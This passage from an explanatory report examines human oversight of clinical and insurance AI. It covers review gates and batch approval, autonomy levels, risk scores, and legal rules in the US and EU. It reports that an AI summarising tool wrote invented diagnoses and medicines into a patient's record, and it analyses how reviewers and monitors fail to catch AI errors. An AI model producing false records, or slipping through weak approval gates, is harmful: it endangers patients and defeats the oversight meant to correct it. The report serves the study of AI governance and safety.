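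Annie's summary falsely said that she had chest pain and shortness of breath, probably from heart disease, and that she had been diagnosed with type 2 diabetes late the previous year. The medicines and doses it listed were also false, and it did not mention tonsillitis. The document supposedly came from "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road, "Health City".

A staff member who checked such summaries noticed the mistake and began to correct it. An NHS representative told Nolan that this person was then distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The man later received an invitation to the yearly diabetic eye screening, presumably because of the false entry. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and she and the man found the AI summary in his notes.

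The reviewer's judgement was sound, and the failure came when the summary was saved. Apparently no check confirmed that the corrected version was the one entering the record. Commit-time authorization, which compares an approval with the exact action as it takes effect, would help only if the reviewer approved the text separately from saving it. If clicking "save" is the approval, the software has no other signal to compare it with, and in this case that signal was wrong. Annie's designers could instead withdraw the original draft as soon as a reviewer starts to edit it. They could also require separate confirmation of any new long-term diagnosis, because other services act on those entries.

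An automated check against a list of real hospitals might have stopped the summary earlier, since "Health Hospital" would not be on it. The address looks like placeholder text, so Annie may have copied a sample letter instead of inventing the illnesses. In that case, a check that the letter named the right patient could have caught the mistake. Anima Health did not answer Nolan's questions, so the cause remains unclear.

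The NHS representative called the incident a one-off human error, but the number of false summaries that reach patients' records depends on the AI's error rate as well as the reviewers'. If 1,000 of 10,000 summaries contained a serious error and reviewers accidentally saved one in 500 of those, two false summaries would enter the records. Halving either rate would reduce that to one, so a practice can work on both.

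The practice would have to compare a sample of its other saved summaries with the original documents to establish that the error was a one-off. This error was discovered because it prompted a letter to someone who knew he did not have diabetes. A false entry about an older patient with several real illnesses could stay in the record for years. An NHS employee told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might never know there was a problem.

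### Approving recommendations in batches

In health insurance, reviewers may approve AI recommendations without judging most of them individually. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes large insurers whose software can produce thousands of recommendations a day about denying claims, checking eligibility and correcting data. Each comes with a confidence score and a suggested action. Reviewers concentrate on the hardest cases, scan the rest for anything odd and approve the batch. The system then records a name and a time, as if someone had decided each case.

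Knight wrote the article for a vendor, CureIS Healthcare. It usefully describes how a gate could fail, but gives no figures for how often insurers work this way or how many of the approvals are wrong.

A reviewer who checks only a sample of a batch can miss every error in it. Suppose a batch contains 500 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and the reviewer opens 25 at random. There is about a 60% chance that she sees no errors, approves the batch and releases all 10. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, she would need to open about 130. If she finds an error, she should hold the whole batch, because correcting only that error would release the other nine.

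Confidence scores can improve these odds if wrong recommendations get lower scores. They are less helpful against a mistake in a rule or a shared data source, because every case it affects may score as high as a correct one. For example, if the insurer's database wrongly shows that a group of patients has lost cover, all their claims may look like routine denials.

The direction of a mistake also matters. An insurer that wrongly pays a claim can try to recover the money, but if it wrongly refuses in advance to pay for a treatment, the patient may go without the treatment while she appeals. An insurer could therefore let software approve straightforward payments in batches but have a person examine each refusal, as Arizona now requires for refusals based on medical necessity.

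Knight also points out that many insurers can show that someone looked at a past decision, but far fewer can recreate the exact data and rules behind it. Suppose a patient appeals in June against a March refusal, and the insurer has updated its eligibility data in between. Without a copy of the March data, nobody can tell whether the reviewer made a mistake or the data did not yet show that the patient was covered. The insurer therefore cannot learn reliably from successful appeals, which are among its few signs that the gate let a wrong refusal through.

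### Agents that still need permission

Utah's plan to let software act alone is unusual. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States who develop, introduce or use healthcare AI. Nearly all said current systems need continuing human oversight, especially for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions. One described the systems as "0% autonomous", and another knew of none that would make a clinical judgement by itself.

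The interviews took place between August and December 2025, mostly before the Utah pilot. Some participants were referred by others, and most were researchers or developers rather than practising clinicians. The study therefore explains why organisations keep people in control but can't show how many do. Because the interviews cover a single period, they also can't establish a trend, although Aránguiz Dias and colleagues write that AI systems operate with decreasing autonomy in practice.

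Participants gave several reasons for keeping people in control. Doctors remain responsible for what happens to their patients, and one participant said a surgeon may distrust a tool because the surgeon is "on the hook". Participants also worried about inconsistent answers. When one participant's team repeatedly asked a group of AI agents which clinical trials a patient could join, the agents sometimes found four and sometimes none. If a hospital's gate checked only the trials the agents listed, it would not detect that an eligible patient had missed out.

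Some participants wanted to restrict what agents do as well as how much freedom they have. An executive responsible for AI strategy would use vendors' agents only for the tasks and data they were built for, not as general reasoning systems. Another preferred AI that monitors, summarises and flags information but leaves all decisions to people. A third said that many start-ups work on billing and prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides before a treatment whether to cover it, because these generally don't involve patient safety. Many billing errors don't affect safety, but wrongly refusing prior authorisation can delay treatment.

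How much freedom an agent can have also depends on the time available to correct its mistakes. One participant thought a moderate error rate might be acceptable in primary care, where doctors can correct mistakes at a follow-up visit, but not in an emergency department, where decisions are often irreversible.

Keeping a person in control takes staff time, and one participant said "verification is probably a bigger bottleneck than generation". If software drafts 200 discharge summaries an hour but doctors can properly check only 30, the hospital can safely release only 30 an hour.

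AI can still save time when people review its output. Another participant described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, implanted devices that send electrical pulses to the brain. It reduced the clinician's work from 15 minutes per patient to 5, even though the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. This is one person's account, not a measured result, and it does not show whether the five-minute review catches the assistant's mistakes.

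## Professional and legal standards: what evidence earns authority to act

Utah had to choose for itself how many patients' renewals doctors should review before Doctronic's software could act alone. Frameworks published in 2026 offer other states and hospitals more principles than numbers. They all recommend giving an AI system authority only as evidence about it builds up, but they don't provide evidence that following their recommendations makes patients safer.

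### Five levels, from information to delegated action

The viewpoint article *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, November 2026) divides clinical AI into five levels of autonomy. A level applies to one task and action in a particular workflow, so the same agent can be at several levels at once. The last column below applies the levels to the apixaban case.

| Level | What the system does | Example |
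|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Supplies information | Shows that apixaban is on the home list but not the ward list |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends a course of action | Writes "restart apixaban" in a message to the doctor |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that takes effect once a person authorises it | Fills in the prescription for the doctor to sign |
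| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits without approval for each case | Sends the prescription if the chart meets the hospital's conditions |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care and adapts what it does | Stops, restarts and adjusts the drug over the following months |

The boundary between A1 and A2 separates advice from a prepared order. A doctor who reads "restart apixaban" still has to open the prescribing screen and choose a dose, and she may notice the stop order while doing so. A prepared order removes those steps. Liu and Liu therefore require a person to give explicit, informed and case-specific authorisation before the order is released.

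If a prescription goes through automatically when nobody objects within an hour, nobody has explicitly authorised it. If the doctor sees only the cardiologist's letter and not the gastroenterologist's note, her approval is explicit but poorly informed. An insurer's reviewer who approves 500 recommendations with one click has not authorised any particular case.

At A3, the system can act without anyone authorising the individual case at the time. The first phase of the Utah pilot is therefore A2, and the second would be A3 even if doctors reviewed every renewal soon afterwards. An insurer that approves recommendations in batches is in effect running an A3 system, although its records show a person's name beside each decision.

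Liu and Liu also describe a system by three features that don't determine its level: how much it influences the decision, how far into the future its effects reach, and whether it can adapt its scope. For example, a prepared prescription for one day's tablets and one for a year's supply are both A2, but a mistake in the second could do harm for much longer.

### The safety case and when to withdraw authority

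Two documents would govern each system. An automation scope of practice records what the system may do and under what conditions. An autonomy safety case links that authority to evidence from the actual deployment and to the remaining risks. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

If the hospital wanted to move apixaban restarts from A2 to A3, its safety case could report how often doctors rejected the agent's prepared restarts, and how many of the approved ones led to a bleed or contradicted the chart. It would also have to address known weaknesses, such as stop orders that doctors record only in free text. The agent's score on a medical exam would add little, because the exam doesn't test it on a hospital's incomplete medicine lists.

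*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes a different way to set an automation scope of practice. A hospital divides its workflow into tasks and assigns each to one of four tiers according to the task's clinical risk and urgency, how easily someone can check the output, and how much the task depends on a doctor's knowledge of the patient. Signs of severe or irreversible harm, conflicting evidence or possible unfairness then trigger more review. Finally, the hospital decides who may act on the output and who must supervise.

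Tier 0 covers tasks that doctors may not delegate, including high-stakes treatment decisions that could do irreversible harm. The apixaban restart would probably belong there. Drafting a document is normally tier 1, provided the output is low-risk and easy to check and does not directly enable an action. A discharge summary that says "apixaban: continue" fails the last condition, because the family doctor may prescribe from it. A hospital that put all drafting in tier 1 would miss one of the agent's more dangerous outputs.

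Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending actions when the conditions that supported them fail. In the apixaban case, the hospital would withhold one restart if the blood count was missing. It could downgrade all restarts from A3 to A2 after installing a new version of the model, because the safety case describes the old version. After an unexplained bleed, it could suspend the agent's restarts until someone found the cause.

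Greater autonomy is optional in this scheme, and A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task. In a plan like Utah's, by contrast, each successful phase leads to the next. Liu and Liu's examples show how to classify systems but do not establish that any of them is reliable. Liu and Liu want independent researchers to check whether different people would assign a system the same level, how much work the scheme creates and how it affects care.

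### Evidence that has to come before more authority

On 13 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors, released a non-binding framework for AI agents with clinical functions. Kallur's summary for the *National Law Review* quotes the framework's central principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance".

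The framework has four parts:

- **Function:** what the AI does, for which patients and in what setting.
- **Evidence and risk:** what shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails.
- **Authority and oversight:** what it may do, under what conditions and with whose supervision.
- **Accountability:** who is responsible for its risks and outcomes.

The first part matters because one agent can have several functions. Good evidence that the discharge agent finds differences between medicine lists does not show that it can recommend restarting a medicine. For the second part, the AMA recommends a more rigorous review when a failure would be more serious, which is close to the third question of grounding. It also recommends repeating the second and third parts regularly, so that a system can lose authority if its performance falls.

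*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (April 2026) describes only three levels. The AI first monitors and raises alerts, then supports recommendations that a person reviews, and finally takes a limited direct part in operations under supervision. The paper proposes measures for deciding when to move up, including the share of outputs that reviewers change, the share of cases sent to a higher tier that needed it, and the share of actions that stay within the system's authority.

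It leaves the acceptable values of these measures to later work. Some would be hard to set, because if reviewers change only a small share of outputs, the AI could be accurate or the reviewers could be inattentive.

### A risk score for clinical trials

Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, go further and calculate a score. Their framework covers AI agents in drug development, including clinical-trial operations. It first places a system on a ten-step ladder, from retrieving information (1) through recommending (5) and carrying out approved actions (7) to changing its own behaviour over time (10). It then multiplies that number by three others:

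risk = ladder step × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

Reversibility and transparency are each scored from 1, when errors are easy to undo or to trace, to 1.5. Patient impact is scored 1 if there is none, 1.25 if it is indirect, 1.5 if the system affects who can join a trial, and 3 if it affects direct care. A score below 5 is low, 5 to 10 is moderate, 10 to 20 is high, 20 to 35 is very high, and above 35 is critical.

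In one of the paper's examples, an agent plans and runs an analysis of how common a disease is and how doctors treat it. The agent is at step 8 because it pursues a goal through several stages. Its work is easy to rerun and trace, and it affects patients only indirectly, so the score is 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, which counts as high.

The apixaban agent shows how a VITAL score rises with an agent's authority, although VITAL is not meant for hospital wards. If the agent only recommends the restart, and its advice is easily reversible and fully traceable, it scores 5 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 15. That score would normally be rated high, but a floor rule rates anything that affects direct care as at least very high. If the agent sends the prescription itself, with effects that are difficult to reverse and reasoning that is only partly traceable, it scores 7 × 1.5 × 1.25 × 3 ≈ 39, which is rated critical.

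Burugupalli and colleagues base the ladder step on what an agent could do if a control failed, as well as on what it is supposed to do. If the discharge agent is told only to recommend, but its login also allows it to send prescriptions, it belongs at step 7 or higher. Removing that permission would lower its risk, but adding an instruction not to use it would not. A human reviewer does not lower the initial score either. The organisation has to treat the reviewer as a control and show that the review works.

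The category determines how much evidence the organisation needs, including tests of the agent's intermediate steps, because each step can be correct while the result is wrong. For example, when an agent ranks hospitals for a trial, one component may read the protocol correctly and another may find accurate recruitment figures, but the ranking will be misleading if the agent then loses the information about which hospitals have staff available. Similarly, an agent that tries to speed up a slow trial may attribute the delay to the hospitals when the entry criteria are too strict.

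The numbers are less precise than they look. The steps on the ladder are ranks, so step 10 is not necessarily twice as risky as step 5. Small changes in judgement can also change the category. A recommending tool with all three multipliers at 1.25 scores 9.8 at step 5, which is moderate, and 10.7 at step 5.5, which is high. Burugupalli and colleagues call the multipliers illustrative and let organisations adjust them, so an organisation could reduce them to put its system in a lower category. The floor rules limit this for systems that affect eligibility or direct care.

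VITAL's developers drew on 113 publications and documents, a comparison of existing regulations and interviews with 18 experts, and worked through four trial-related uses. Most of the developers work for AstraZeneca, NVIDIA or IQVIA, companies with an interest in a workable standard. They call for tests of whether different assessors and organisations would reach the same results.

| Framework | Evidence required | What determines how much |
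|---|---|---|
| A0–A4 gradient | A safety case with evidence from the actual deployment | The authority requested and the risks that remain |
| AMA | Performance, safety, clinical benefit and fit to the patients | The consequences of failure |
| Staged autonomy | Measured reliability, stability and review results | The next level of authority, with threshold values left open |
| VITAL | Tests of the agent's steps and outputs, plus records and monitoring | A numerical risk score, with pass marks left to each organisation |

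A critical VITAL rating means a hospital should gather a lot of evidence, but it doesn't set how accurate the system has to be. To decide whether 97% agreement with doctors is enough, the hospital still needs estimates of harm and benefit, like those in H/(H + B), and enough cases to measure the error rate. Abu Dhabi's health regulator left the same gap in its October 2026 framework for AI that does work normally reserved for licensed clinicians. A wider clinical scope would require stronger evidence, but later standards will set the thresholds, according to Global Times' *The Department of Health* (2026).

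### Is evidence always enough?

*Beyond the Exam*, an opinion paper from Becker's Hospital Review, argues that AI cannot earn authority over some decisions, however capable it becomes. It says humans should keep that authority because tests can show that a system performs like a doctor, but not that anyone can hold it accountable as they would a doctor.

In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and Porter (2025) instead propose that AI act alone on a subset of cases that meet set criteria and support clinicians on the rest. They expect this to perform better than existing ways of combining people and AI, and it could reduce review time.

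The disagreement is partly about whether accountability requires a person to be responsible for each decision. A hospital could instead be accountable for choosing which cases to delegate, as it already is for its equipment. That seems reasonable for a reminder that a blood test is due. It is less convincing for the apixaban restart, because that decision depends on whether the woman is more afraid of a stroke or a bleed. Better predictions would help her choose, but they could not determine which outcome she would rather risk.

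### What US and EU law requires

Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, some software that advises health professionals is not regulated as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations. The intent must be that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations to diagnose or treat a patient.

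The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these legally binding conditions in nonbinding guidance, which it revised in January 2026. It recommends a plain-language account of how the software works, including its data and validation. It doubts that a professional who must act immediately can independently review the basis for a recommendation. In the revision, the FDA also gave some leeway to software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate.

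The discharge agent could probably meet the review condition when it only advises, provided that the doctor can see the stop order and the gastroenterologist's note along with the letter. An agent that sends the prescription itself would do more than recommend, so it would not qualify for this exemption. Advice that goes directly to patients does not qualify either. In 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, which advises adults with type 2 diabetes on insulin doses, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and the software can withhold advice or tell a patient to seek help. It resembles A3 because it can advise a patient without a clinician approving each dose.

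The exemption depends on whether a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation, but it does not require evidence that doctors do so successfully. The doctors in the planted-error experiment could read every draft and still missed most of the errors, so a hospital cannot assume that exempt software is safe. *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a Cognizant blog post, gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis in one external validation. As decision support, the model had no FDA clearance and was subject only to hospitals' own governance. The example shows how much can depend on a hospital's own tests, although it does not show that the FDA would have found the problem.

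The EU's AI Act instead regulates the oversight itself. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action, so an A3 system could comply. Cognizant explains that Article 26 requires the organisation using the AI to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

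These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. That leaves time to test whether the required awareness of automation bias helps. None of the clinician experiments described earlier compared reviewers who had been warned about automation bias with reviewers who had not.

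### Why software may approve a claim but not deny it

Some US state laws require a health professional to review an insurer's decision to deny care, but not its decision to approve it. Arizona's HB 2175 requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must use independent medical judgement and cannot rely solely on someone else's recommendation. California's SB 1120 bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and leaves that decision to a doctor or another qualified health professional.

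Decision theory gives one reason for the asymmetry. Suppose a necessary treatment is worth 10 to the patient, while paying for an unnecessary one wastes 1. The insurer should then approve any treatment with more than a 1/11 chance, or about 9%, of being necessary. Software with only moderate confidence could safely approve most requests, but it would need to be more than about 91% sure that a treatment was unnecessary before denying it.

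The state laws go further, because they require a person to review even a denial that the software rates 95% likely to be correct. Wrong denials at that confidence level harm patients by 0.5 per case on average (5% of 10), so a review that catches all of them is worthwhile if its burden is below 0.5. If the reviewer catches only a third of them, the limit falls to about 0.17. The laws can therefore do a lot of good only if medical directors really examine the cases.

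Another reason is that a doctor has usually already examined the patient and asked for the treatment. An approval lets the doctor's decision go ahead, while a denial overrides it. No doctor made such a decision before the apixaban proposal, so a hospital can't infer that its agents may safely approve things by themselves.

An insurer could also avoid denying a request by leaving it in a queue, which has the same result for a patient who needs treatment this week. California's law covers delays as well as denials, but a rule that covers only denials needs separate time limits to prevent this. Medical directors who see only requests that the software would not approve may also start to assume that each one deserves a denial. To reduce this bias, insurers could mix in some requests that the software approved and hide its recommendations from the directors.

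The AMA wants stricter limits. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that in June 2026 it adopted a policy opposing the use of autonomous or semi-autonomous AI in place of a doctor's review in coverage decisions. TechTarget's account does not limit the policy to denials. If insurers also applied it to approvals, a patient might have to wait for a doctor to approve a request that software could approve in seconds. That wait would be a false hold with little safety benefit, unless the treatment itself was likely to harm the patient.

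### Does a named reviewer protect the patient?

Many of these standards rely on a human reviewer, and people disagree about what the reviewer achieves. *AI liability*, an opinion article in Becker's Hospital Review, argues that a clinician should make every final decision about diagnosis and treatment. It also argues that the amount of review should depend on the clinical risk and the model's uncertainty, and that clinicians should record why they override the AI. On this view, review prevents failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, and the record shows afterwards who decided what.

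Critics worry that the reviewer may only be there to take the blame. A 2025 white paper from the University of York's Center for Assuring Autonomy and two partners warns that clinicians could become "liability sinks", bearing all the legal responsibility even when the AI is at fault, according to Today Headline's *AI's perceived burden hinders health care adoption, study finds*. Clinicians in the underlying research preferred AI that highlighted relevant data, such as risk scores, without recommending a treatment (A0 rather than A1 in Liu and Liu's terms).

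The phrase "human in the loop" can hide this disagreement. The American Medical Informatics Association calls the concept "widely endorsed but poorly defined" and separates three loops: clinicians and patients help design the tool, clinicians decide whether to accept its output for a patient, and a governance process controls its approval. A hospital could have a careful governance committee and still give the doctor on the ward ten seconds to review each prescription. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* adds that existing frameworks do not clearly define how oversight should grow with autonomy or what level of review remains meaningful.

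Under a more useful test from Burugupalli and colleagues, oversight is effective only if the reviewer has enough time, information and authority to prevent or contain the harm. The insurer's reviewer with 500 recommendations lacks time. A doctor who sees the agent's summary of the chart but not the gastroenterologist's note lacks information, and a junior doctor who can't overrule a consultant's standing order lacks authority.

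A reviewer can meet all three conditions and still miss errors, so an organisation also has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. If they catch few, the review does little to protect patients and mainly gives the hospital a record of whom to blame.

Liability rules also affect what reviewers do. If a doctor can be sued for approving a bad recommendation but not for rejecting a good one, she has a reason to reject too many. In November 2026, the AMA decided to seek laws that protect doctors from liability when they choose not to use an AI tool or decline its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Such laws would protect a doctor who has good reasons to distrust the tool, but they could also protect one who ignores sound advice, as clinicians in the randomised Penda trial sometimes did.

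Under the same policy, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when a defective AI product harms a patient. A difficult case falls between the two rules, when a doctor accepts a wrong recommendation from a product that is not clearly defective. In a World Health Organization survey of its European region, cited by Becker's Hospital Review, only four countries reported having liability standards for AI errors.

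Suppose the doctor approves the apixaban restart on day 6 and the woman bleeds. The vendor may point out that the hospital chose which documents the agent could read, and the hospital may point to the doctor's signature. The AMA framework would divide responsibility according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent the harm. If the hospital had designed an approval screen that left out the gastroenterologist's note, it would carry much of the responsibility and would be best able to fix the screen.
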